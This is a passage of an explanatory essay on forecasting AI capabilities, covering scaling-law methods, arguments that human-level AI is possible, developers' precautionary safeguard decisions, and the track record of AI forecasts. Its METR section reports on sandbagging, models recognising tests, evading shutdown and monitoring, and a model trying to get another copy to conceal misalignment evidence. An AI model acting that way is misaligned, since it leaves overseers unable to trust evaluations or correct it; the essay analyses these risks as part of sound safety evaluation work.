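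Three methods published in 2026 do better, though each predicts something different. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining computation after all later training. Using thousands of public models, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should not exceed, then checked it against models from the following months. On four of six tests, the proportion under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. A curve drawn far too high would also pass that check, because 100% is within 2 points of 98%, but the fit was also stable on a second measure that penalises distance between the curve and the scores. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The checks covered only the range of computation used for the earlier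 models, so they don't show how well the curve predicts scores for models trained with more.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves, even though the curves were given the model's true future loss. This helps a developer decide whether to continue a run that has already begun, but it does not forecast how a larger model will perform before its training starts.

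The method closest to what Wei asked for is a way of giving small models help. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made hard tests easier by adjustable amounts. They showed a model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence its choice of tokens. With enough help, even models that score near zero begin to get answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases. More help has much the same effect as more scale, so one formula can cover both:

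accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

C is the logarithm of the model's training computation or size, and H is the amount of help. The researchers fit the other six constants to the small models' results. The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, which takes accuracy from L to A. F is a floor on accuracy for models that are still guessing. Setting H to zero and C to a larger model's value gives a forecast of that model's accuracy on the original test.

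van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on a set of models built for studying scale. The models they used for the fit had at most 10²⁰ operations of training and scored about 2% or less on school mathematics problems. For a model with a thousand times as much training, the forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations reduced that only to 12. Across several families of models and three tests, help cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

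So later improvement can sometimes be predicted while scores are still flat, at least for a known test with written solutions. However, the large models already existed, so this was a test on held-out results rather than a forecast made in advance. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero, because predicting another zero would be trivial. They therefore give little idea of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

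### How much "it might emerge" adds

Saying that an ability no current model has might emerge with more scale should not, by itself, change anyone's estimate of whether it will. The remark is equally true of every task that models fail, including those they will keep failing, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

The history of emergence can still supply a starting estimate. If 20 of every 100 tasks at chance rose above it with the next tenfold increase in computation, 20% would be a reasonable estimate for a task we knew nothing else about. A list of emergent abilities cannot provide this number, because it contains only the successes. Someone would have to list the tasks at chance before the increase and then count how many rose above it. Wei and colleagues mentioned chess and challenging mathematics among the tasks still at chance in 2022. Models have since become very good at mathematics, but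 reinforcement learning and long chains of thought contributed a great deal, so the improvement cannot be attributed to scale alone.

A score of zero is not strong evidence against an ability either. Suppose a model on the ten-token task is equally likely to have no ability or to get each token right half the time. A zero on 100 questions lowers the probability that it has this partial ability from 50% to 48%. A zero on 1,000 questions lowers it to about 27%, because a model with partial ability would probably have got at least one answer right.

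Evidence about the particular ability, such as rising partial credit, success with hints, or a known precursor inside the network, can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that success with hints increases for 80% of the abilities that later arrive and 20% of those that do not. Seeing such an increase would then raise an estimate from 20% to 50%. These percentages are invented, and the hint experiments have not yet measured how often success with hints increases for abilities that do not arrive.

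The argument is much stronger for the claim that some unforeseen ability will appear. If 100 dangerous abilities each had an independent 2% chance of appearing in the next model, the chance of getting at least one would be about 87%. That could justify precautions against surprises in general, but each ability would still have only a 2% chance of appearing.

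## The human brain and the laws of physics as arguments for possibility

The human brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence, so no law of nature can forbid physical objects from having it. This is a better argument that human-level AI is possible than the suggestion that such AI might emerge with scale.

### From brains to computers

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a version of this argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that the brain is a machine and that within centuries people will be able to emulate it, copying its workings in a computer closely enough to reproduce what it does. Emulating it would produce human-level AI, so he concluded that such AI is coming unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. Most scientists accept the premise that the brain is a machine. But the claim that people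 will be able to emulate it is a forecast about technology, which the existence of brains does little to support.

The argument also assumes that a computer can do whatever a brain does. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) finds it natural that a machine must be able to, but simulating an organ on a computer doesn't always reproduce what the organ does. A simulated kidney, for example, doesn't clean blood. The inference is safer when the product is information. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) points out that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is good.

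In his Gifford Lecture *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, Hilary Putnam gave a short proof that some program could match a person's output. A person lives for a finite time, and other people perceive the person's words and actions with only limited accuracy. A program can approximate any physical process to a fixed accuracy over a finite time. So a finite set of programs could reproduce what the person says and does in any circumstances the person might meet.

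Putnam thought this proved "too much and too little". It proves too much because it applies to every physical system with a limited lifetime, including systems that nobody would understand better as programs. It proves too little for people who believe that even an immortal person with unlimited memory would be equivalent to a program. It also sets no limit on the program's size, so the program could be too large for anyone to write or run.

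Putnam found it far more interesting to ask whether anyone could simulate human intelligence in practice. He had already asked, in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, why people thought it was time to decide what might be possible in principle. In the lecture he allowed that one general method of learning might be enough for a machine to pick up language and background knowledge, but he saw nobody with "any interesting ideas" about how it would work. Backpropagation was already known, and it has since turned out to be such a method for much of language, given enough text. Noam Chomsky had told him that nobody could simulate even the language needed to buy milk at a shop without simulating the whole of human intellect. Language models can now manage that conversation without matching people at everything.

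### Deutsch's principle

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, makes a more general claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that for every physical transformation, either the laws of nature forbid it or it is "achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in Nat Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*). Deutsch reasons that if people could never bring about some transformation, no matter what they knew, this would be a regularity in nature, and a law would have to explain it.

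Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* acknowledges that this can sound like a tautology, since people can do what they know how to do. It responds that Deutsch is denying that progress has any barrier other than the laws of physics, without guaranteeing that people will succeed.

The principle allows the knowledge to be arbitrarily hard to find. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes to make a 2,000-digit number. Anyone who knew the primes could write them down in minutes, but no known method could find them on an existing computer. Deutsch's wording also covers transformations "in a given time with given resources", so the laws of nature might permit human-level AI but forbid achieving it with a particular amount of time and resources.

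Deutsch's principle concerns all the laws of nature, including those people haven't discovered, so it needs a stronger premise than "nothing we know forbids it." Physicists can say only that no known law forbids a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. But the human brain shows that no law, known or unknown, forbids human-level intelligence.

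Deutsch extends the argument to computers by appealing to the universality of computation. In his 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, he writes that a program with "enough time and memory" can emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as saying that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s, using the quantum theory of computation. The proof assumes that current quantum theory is correct about the systems in question, which Penrose denies for the brain. It also doesn't show that the emulation would be fast, since an ordinary computer may need exponentially more time than the quantum system it simulates.

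Deutsch, like most researchers in his field, doubts that the brain's abilities depend on quantum computation. If he is right, running a human-level program may not take very much computing power, in which case the main difficulty would be finding the program. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, and a single advanced AI chip can do about that many.

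### Evolution and observer selection

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without planning, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This is evidence about how hard such intelligence is to produce only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) why the evolution of intelligent life on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on one in ten suitable planets, or alternatively on one in 10²⁰. If the universe is large enough for it to evolve somewhere, then in both cases everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Finding that it evolved on Earth therefore favors neither hypothesis over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1).

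Some philosophers instead hold that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, because those hypotheses make our existence more likely. On that view, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The strength of the evolutionary argument depends partly on which side is right, and the dispute is unresolved.

Other animals provide evidence that is less open to this objection. Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in distantly related species. Octopuses solve complicated problems, although their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, when nervous systems were still simple. This suggests that the evolution of clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems did not require extraordinary luck. It is only weak evidence about the earlier steps, or about human language, which has evolved only once as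 far as anyone knows.

Even if evolution did not get lucky, its search was enormous. Bostrom estimated in 2014 that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Engineers may find methods that need far less computation, but evolution's success does not show that they will.

None of this weakens the argument from the brain. However lucky evolution was to find the design, it now works in eight billion people.

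Observer selection also affects Guerzhoy's argument that anyone who calls the production of language users intractable must accept either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks P = NP is clearly the easier of the two to accept, because doubting P ≠ NP is merely unusual. In William Gasarch's 2019 poll of researchers, 88% believed that P ≠ NP. But Guerzhoy also mentions that a selection effect might explain the unlikely event. In a large enough universe, even a very rare event will happen somewhere, and the people it produces should not be surprised that it happened on their planet. The universe might have to be unimaginably large for this explanation to work, though some cosmologists think it is infinite.

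A sceptic can also avoid the choice. As with the Ingenia theorem, the general problem may be intractable, but evolution had to solve only one case of it, which may have been easy. Guerzhoy's argument therefore applies only to someone who says that this case was intractable.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, a computer scientist and a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

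1. The brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating the brain requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can do this for a complex system.

The parts of a complex system change one another as they interact. The system's next behaviour can depend on its whole history, and averaging over its past behaviour loses information. Landgrebe and Smith infer that no sample of past behaviour is an adequate basis for a statistical model of the system.

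Rapaport replies that step 4 could mean either that nobody knows a suitable kind of mathematics or that none can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, and they compare it to Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. But they offer no such proof, relying instead on the failure of existing methods and on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whom they cite as ruling out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, someone could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever explain the motion of the planets. Landgrebe and Smith also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, but they cite no law against human-level AI comparable to the laws of physics that rule out perpetual motion.

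Steps 2 and 3 are weaker still. As Rapaport notes, people vary, and a machine only has to perform within the human range. It does not have to predict what any particular person would do. Similarly, small errors in a weather model's starting data grow so quickly that its forecast for a particular day is of little use more than about two weeks ahead, yet the model continues to produce realistic storms. Landgrebe and Smith write that approximate models of complex systems "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport interprets this as a claim about NP, but it reads more naturally as a description of growing errors. If so, it supports only the conclusion that nobody can predict exactly what a given person will say next month.

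Landgrebe and Smith also hold machines to a higher standard than people meet. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models trained on existing text now respond appropriately in most conversations, though not all, and people sometimes fail too.

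Rapaport compares the whole argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison explains what is wrong with the argument, but it does not show that anyone has a method that would work.

### The explanation Deutsch thinks is missing

Deutsch is certain that human-level AI is possible, but he wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress towards it in six decades. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believes that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising them. Nobody knows how to program this process, and he thinks it will take a breakthrough in philosophy. Velthoven and Marcus quote him in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (2024) as saying that expecting to build such a mind without first understanding it is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

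These views are consistent, but evolution produced human minds without any understanding of how they work. Deutsch could answer that evolution took billions of years and that variation and selection resemble guessing and criticism, but he would then be conceding that a search can succeed even if nobody understands its target. Training a neural network is also such a search, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence that training will fail.

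Velthoven and Marcus go further and say that current AI cannot produce new explanations, because it learns to imitate its training data. AI proofs of famous conjectures have since made this claim hard to defend. Deutsch's own essay says that only a brain can understand why there are infinitely many primes, an understanding that comes from a proof. Velthoven and Marcus allow that an AI might output an explanation, but say that a person has to recognise it as one, so by their definition nothing an AI wrote could count against their claim.

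Deutsch also suggests that a single idea may be the only thing missing. Apes lack the ability to create explanations, so he infers that the information for it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. At most, this shows that a chimpanzee's brain needs only a small change to become a human one. A small change to a large program can have a big effect because of everything the program already does, and engineers do not have a chimpanzee's brain to start from.

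### What follows about a method or a date

Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle is a good reply to anyone who treats possibility as a reason to expect something. But it is an unfair comparison with AI, because people do think, while no pig flies. Bats are a better comparison, because their existence proves that a mammal can fly but doesn't show how to breed a flying pig or how many generations it would take.

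The table shows how much support the brain gives to increasingly specific claims.

| Claim | Support from the brain | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| A physical object can have human-level intelligence | Conclusive | Nothing |
| A digital computer can have it | Strong | A reason to think computers can simulate the relevant physics |
| Engineers can build such a computer with realistic resources | Some | Estimates of the cost of finding and running the program |
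| Training larger language models will achieve it | Almost none | Results from language models |
| It will happen by 2035 | Almost none | Evidence about the rate of progress, funding and people's choices |

Brains would exist whether or not training language models could produce human-level intelligence, so their existence is not evidence that it will. It is not evidence about when human-level AI will arrive either, because the argument from the brain was as good in 1956 as it is now. Birds similarly showed that flight was possible, but people had watched them for thousands of years before the first aeroplane flew in 1903, using wings that did not flap.

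The brain shows that a physical object can think as people do, unless human thought depends on something non-physical. Any supposed proof that machines cannot do something people can do must contain a mistake if it would apply equally to brains. Landgrebe and Smith's argument has this problem. They argue that machines will fall short because the world is full of complex systems, but people live in the same world. Penrose's argument avoids the problem because he thinks the brain uses physics that computers cannot simulate.

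The human brain is a working example only of abilities that people have. The claim that a computer could run an emulated brain a thousand times faster extends the argument modestly. But someone who claims that AI could predict the stock market a year ahead can say only that no known law of physics forbids it.

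## Safety decisions made because a capability could not be ruled out

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new AI model before releasing it, often without knowing whether the model has a dangerous ability. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model under stricter safeguards than before, while saying they did not know whether the model needed them. A safeguard may be worth using even if the model probably lacks the ability, so being unable to rule the ability out can be part of a good reason to add one, though it is a poor reason to believe the model has the ability.

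### When a small probability justifies a safeguard

The figures in this example are invented. A company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could give real help to someone planning a catastrophic attack. If the model could, there is a 1% chance that someone would carry out such an attack with its help within a year, causing $100 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would prevent 80% of these attacks. The expected saving is

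0.10 × 0.01 × 0.80 × $100 billion = $80 million

The company should therefore pay for the safeguard, even though it is 90% sure that the model cannot help an attacker. The safeguard is worth its cost unless the probability that the model can help an attacker is below 2.5%.

So the company needs at least a rough probability. "We cannot rule it out" is equally true at 40% and at one in a million, but on these figures only the first would justify the safeguard. Delaying the release at a cost of $2 billion would not be worthwhile even if the model certainly had the ability, because the expected damage would be $1 billion. Someone could also use the formula to justify any precaution by assuming a large enough disaster, or to reject any precaution by assuming that a delayed model would have saved enough lives.

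A good enough test can change the decision. Suppose a test never gives a false alarm and would detect the ability 90% of the time. If the model shows no sign of the ability, the probability falls from 10% to 1.1%, and the company can do without the safeguard. If the test would detect the ability only half the time, the probability falls to 5.3%, and the company should keep the safeguard.

### Claude Opus 4

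Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. As of May 2025, its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it also had to apply them to any model that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

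Most of the company's tests were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. A model that does badly on such a test probably lacks the ability, but one that does well may still lack it. Rule-in evaluations, which could show that a model has the ability, are much harder to run because they typically require trials with people.

In one such trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that risk would remain acceptable up to 2.8 times and that five times would mean significant additional risk. The result was below the 2.8 limit, but the company considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable, since each average had a margin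 of 13 points and the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. However, every participant made critical errors.

The other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% as ruling the ability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other when given five attempts. It beat experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model reported substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, or how well help in a test predicts help in the real world.

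Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, and might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. It asserts that Opus 4 was below the next level, ASL-4, and that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards before a later model required them, which would have been a reason to adopt them even if Opus 4 was certainly below the ASL-3 threshold.

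As a precaution, Anthropic added language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful material, and it tightened security against theft of the model. The monitoring needed only moderate extra computing power, though it sometimes blocks legitimate requests.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has High biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but would treat it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the model had the ability, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".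 The safeguards included refusing dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review.

The decision makes sense only if the company had some evidence that the system might be near the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, repeats the classification for GPT-5 in almost the same words and gives an example of such evidence. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, every model that OpenAI compared beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

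SecureBio, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, found it about as capable in biology as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not treated as High. The stricter classification of GPT-5 is therefore not evidence that it could do more than o3, and may only mean that OpenAI had become less willing to take the risk. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce the risk of nuclear and biological disasters, praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for definitive evidence.

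### METR's argument that GPT-5 lacked dangerous abilities

After examining GPT-5 for three weeks, METR tentatively concluded that it was unlikely to be able to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, mislead them significantly about its abilities or sabotage their work, or survive as a "rogue" system that gets its own resources and evades shutdown. METR thought this would probably remain true after a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

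The main evidence was METR's estimate that GPT-5 could complete software tasks 2 hours 15 minutes long half the time, with a range from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR also found at least seven tasks on which GPT-5 always failed, and was confident that these failures reflected real limitations. Not finding the capability is useful evidence here, because a model that could do most of an AI researcher's job should be able to finish software tasks of several hours.

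But the argument works only if the model was trying to do well. Deliberately doing badly, known as sandbagging, would produce the same results. METR used another AI model to check GPT-5's written reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test, and once correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR accepted that a capable enough model could defeat these checks, but thought that doing so undetected was well beyond GPT-5.

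METR also depended on information from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls this an "assurance checklist".

| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not given GPT-5 a reason to hide information or mislead testers | Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| GPT-5 was not suddenly much better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotage | Its measured abilities fitted the growth in training computation, and its reasoning was no harder to monitor than METR would assume |
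| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no contrary evidence and no technique that would drastically improve the results |

In November 2025 METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and stated that it had not independently verified OpenAI's assurances. Looking six months ahead, METR's aggressive projection for OpenAI's models was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought that even 20 hours would be too little for the dangers it was considering, partly because AI agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on software tests. This conclusion also depended on an assumption, because METR could not rule out a break in the trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close to the projected figure by early 2026, so the projection was less extreme than it may have looked.

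By June 2026 it was harder to assume that models were not hiding anything, because OpenAI had reported incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR (2026) warned that further training might simply make models better at evading the monitoring system. It wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

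### How the judgements changed in 2026

Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are also available.

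Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress two years of progress into one. It also dropped the implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low, though it kept its existing safeguards.

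Anthropic now distinguishes between a model's ability to help with known weapons and its ability to provide the rare expertise needed to develop new ones. It wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as having the first ability. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it went further and judged that the model does have the first ability but, "with some uncertainty", lacks the second. The company limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and kept the same biological safeguards for the more widely available Claude Fable 5.1. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, notes that the judgement about the second ability depends mostly on the model's failures in tests run by people, such as failures to show strategic judgement or produce expert-level ideas.

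Anthropic's 2026 standard was weaker than the one it used for Opus 4 in 2025. For Opus 4, it treated uncertainty about a threshold as enough reason to add the next set of safeguards, and said it could confidently rule out the threshold above. In 2026 it accepted some uncertainty about the higher threshold without adding new biological safeguards. The higher threshold was defined differently in the two cases, so the comparison is not exact.

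In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). Later that year, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, without detailed human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, it described it as the first to reach the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026).

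Doubts about a model's hacking ability are easier to settle than doubts about its ability in biology, because testers can let the model attack a copy of a real system and see whether it gets in. An equally direct biological test would be slow and dangerous.

### Objections to the practice

Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, so if "rule out" meant "prove absent", every model would need every safeguard. In practice, companies use the term more loosely. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, even though people using the model scored 1.70 times as high as people without it in the weapons-planning trial. This looser meaning doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable, and Anthropic did not give a probability in its announcement about Opus 4. If it published even a rough one, outsiders could check whether it was applying the same standard to each model.

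Weak tests can also keep a company uncertain indefinitely. Once models pass every easy test, further passes reveal nothing, and Anthropic admits that its uncertainty makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. A rule that requires safeguards in cases of doubt gives developers some reason to build better tests, since a convincing negative result would save them money. But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic believes its old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. Astra shows that uncertainty can be resolved, at least where direct tests are possible.

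The objection that companies judge themselves is harder to answer. They choose the tests, set the thresholds and can rewrite the rules. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The review *ChatGPT Agent* argues that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim by OpenAI that it had met its own security standard. Williams and Freund make a similar criticism of Anthropic's new risk reports, which require independent expert review only in narrow circumstances. They still prefer the new policy to promises that the company would not keep, and value Anthropic's commitment to explain why it goes ahead with a model.

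Outside evaluators such as METR are a partial remedy. They can disagree with a company's conclusions, but they often depend on the company for access and information. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. METR also pointed out that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to address them would already have passed, because even before the model's public release, OpenAI could use it internally and thieves could steal it.

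## How past forecasts of AI turned out

A company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability needs at least a rough forecast of how likely its next model is to have it. People have published AI forecasts with specific dates since the 1950s, and several contests have scored such forecasts in recent years. Forecasters in those contests have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the best-known failed forecasts, however, from the 1960s to driverless cars, people overestimated how quickly AI would progress.

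### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those that had already failed. A forecaster's date can also move later as time passes. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed 1978, but by 1970 his guess was about 1994.

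When later forecasts of human-level AI resemble earlier ones that failed, the resemblance shows only that the later forecasters had no better method. Their forecasts could still be correct, since someone who says "twenty years" every year may eventually be right. Past failures therefore don't justify the conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that human-level AI will always be twenty years away.

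The collection is also a poor sample of what people thought. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts he examined from it came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, did in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. They found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, all made by extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Most early AI papers gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write one down.

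A 1972 survey suggests that famous optimists such as Herbert Simon, who had expected human-level AI within twenty years, were by then a minority even within the field. In the survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. But the majority who expected human-level AI by 2022 were also wrong.

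Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI within decades, partly because the earlier forecasts had embarrassed them. The next wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Few people predicted human-level AI during this wave, although its collapse is often counted as another failure of such predictions.

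### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI's results in mathematics and on language tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

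| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the four outcomes together would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

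Experts may have forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters because people who specialise in a technology expect a lot from it, rather than because they knew anything special about AI. Experts also expected more than superforecasters did from climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

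Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicts no change or a rule that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule. The questions happened to favor these rules somewhat, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

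### Other scored forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had found a larger forecasting error on the MATH benchmark. When he ran a forecasting contest with cash prizes in 2021, the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the second figure was surprisingly high. Google's Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. Scores on the MMLU benchmark also beat the forecast, by about ten points. But progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers can still recognize deliberately altered pictures.

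Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for a general bias in a larger set of forecasts. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts, and 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias toward overestimating or underestimating progress. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the computing and publication measures are weak indicators of AI progress. One counted the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a given half-year depends partly on conference deadlines.

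These forecasts were only slightly better than chance and worse than the site's average, even though prize money was offered. Forecasting platforms generally do better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

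The forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the values of several measures at the end of that year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
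| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

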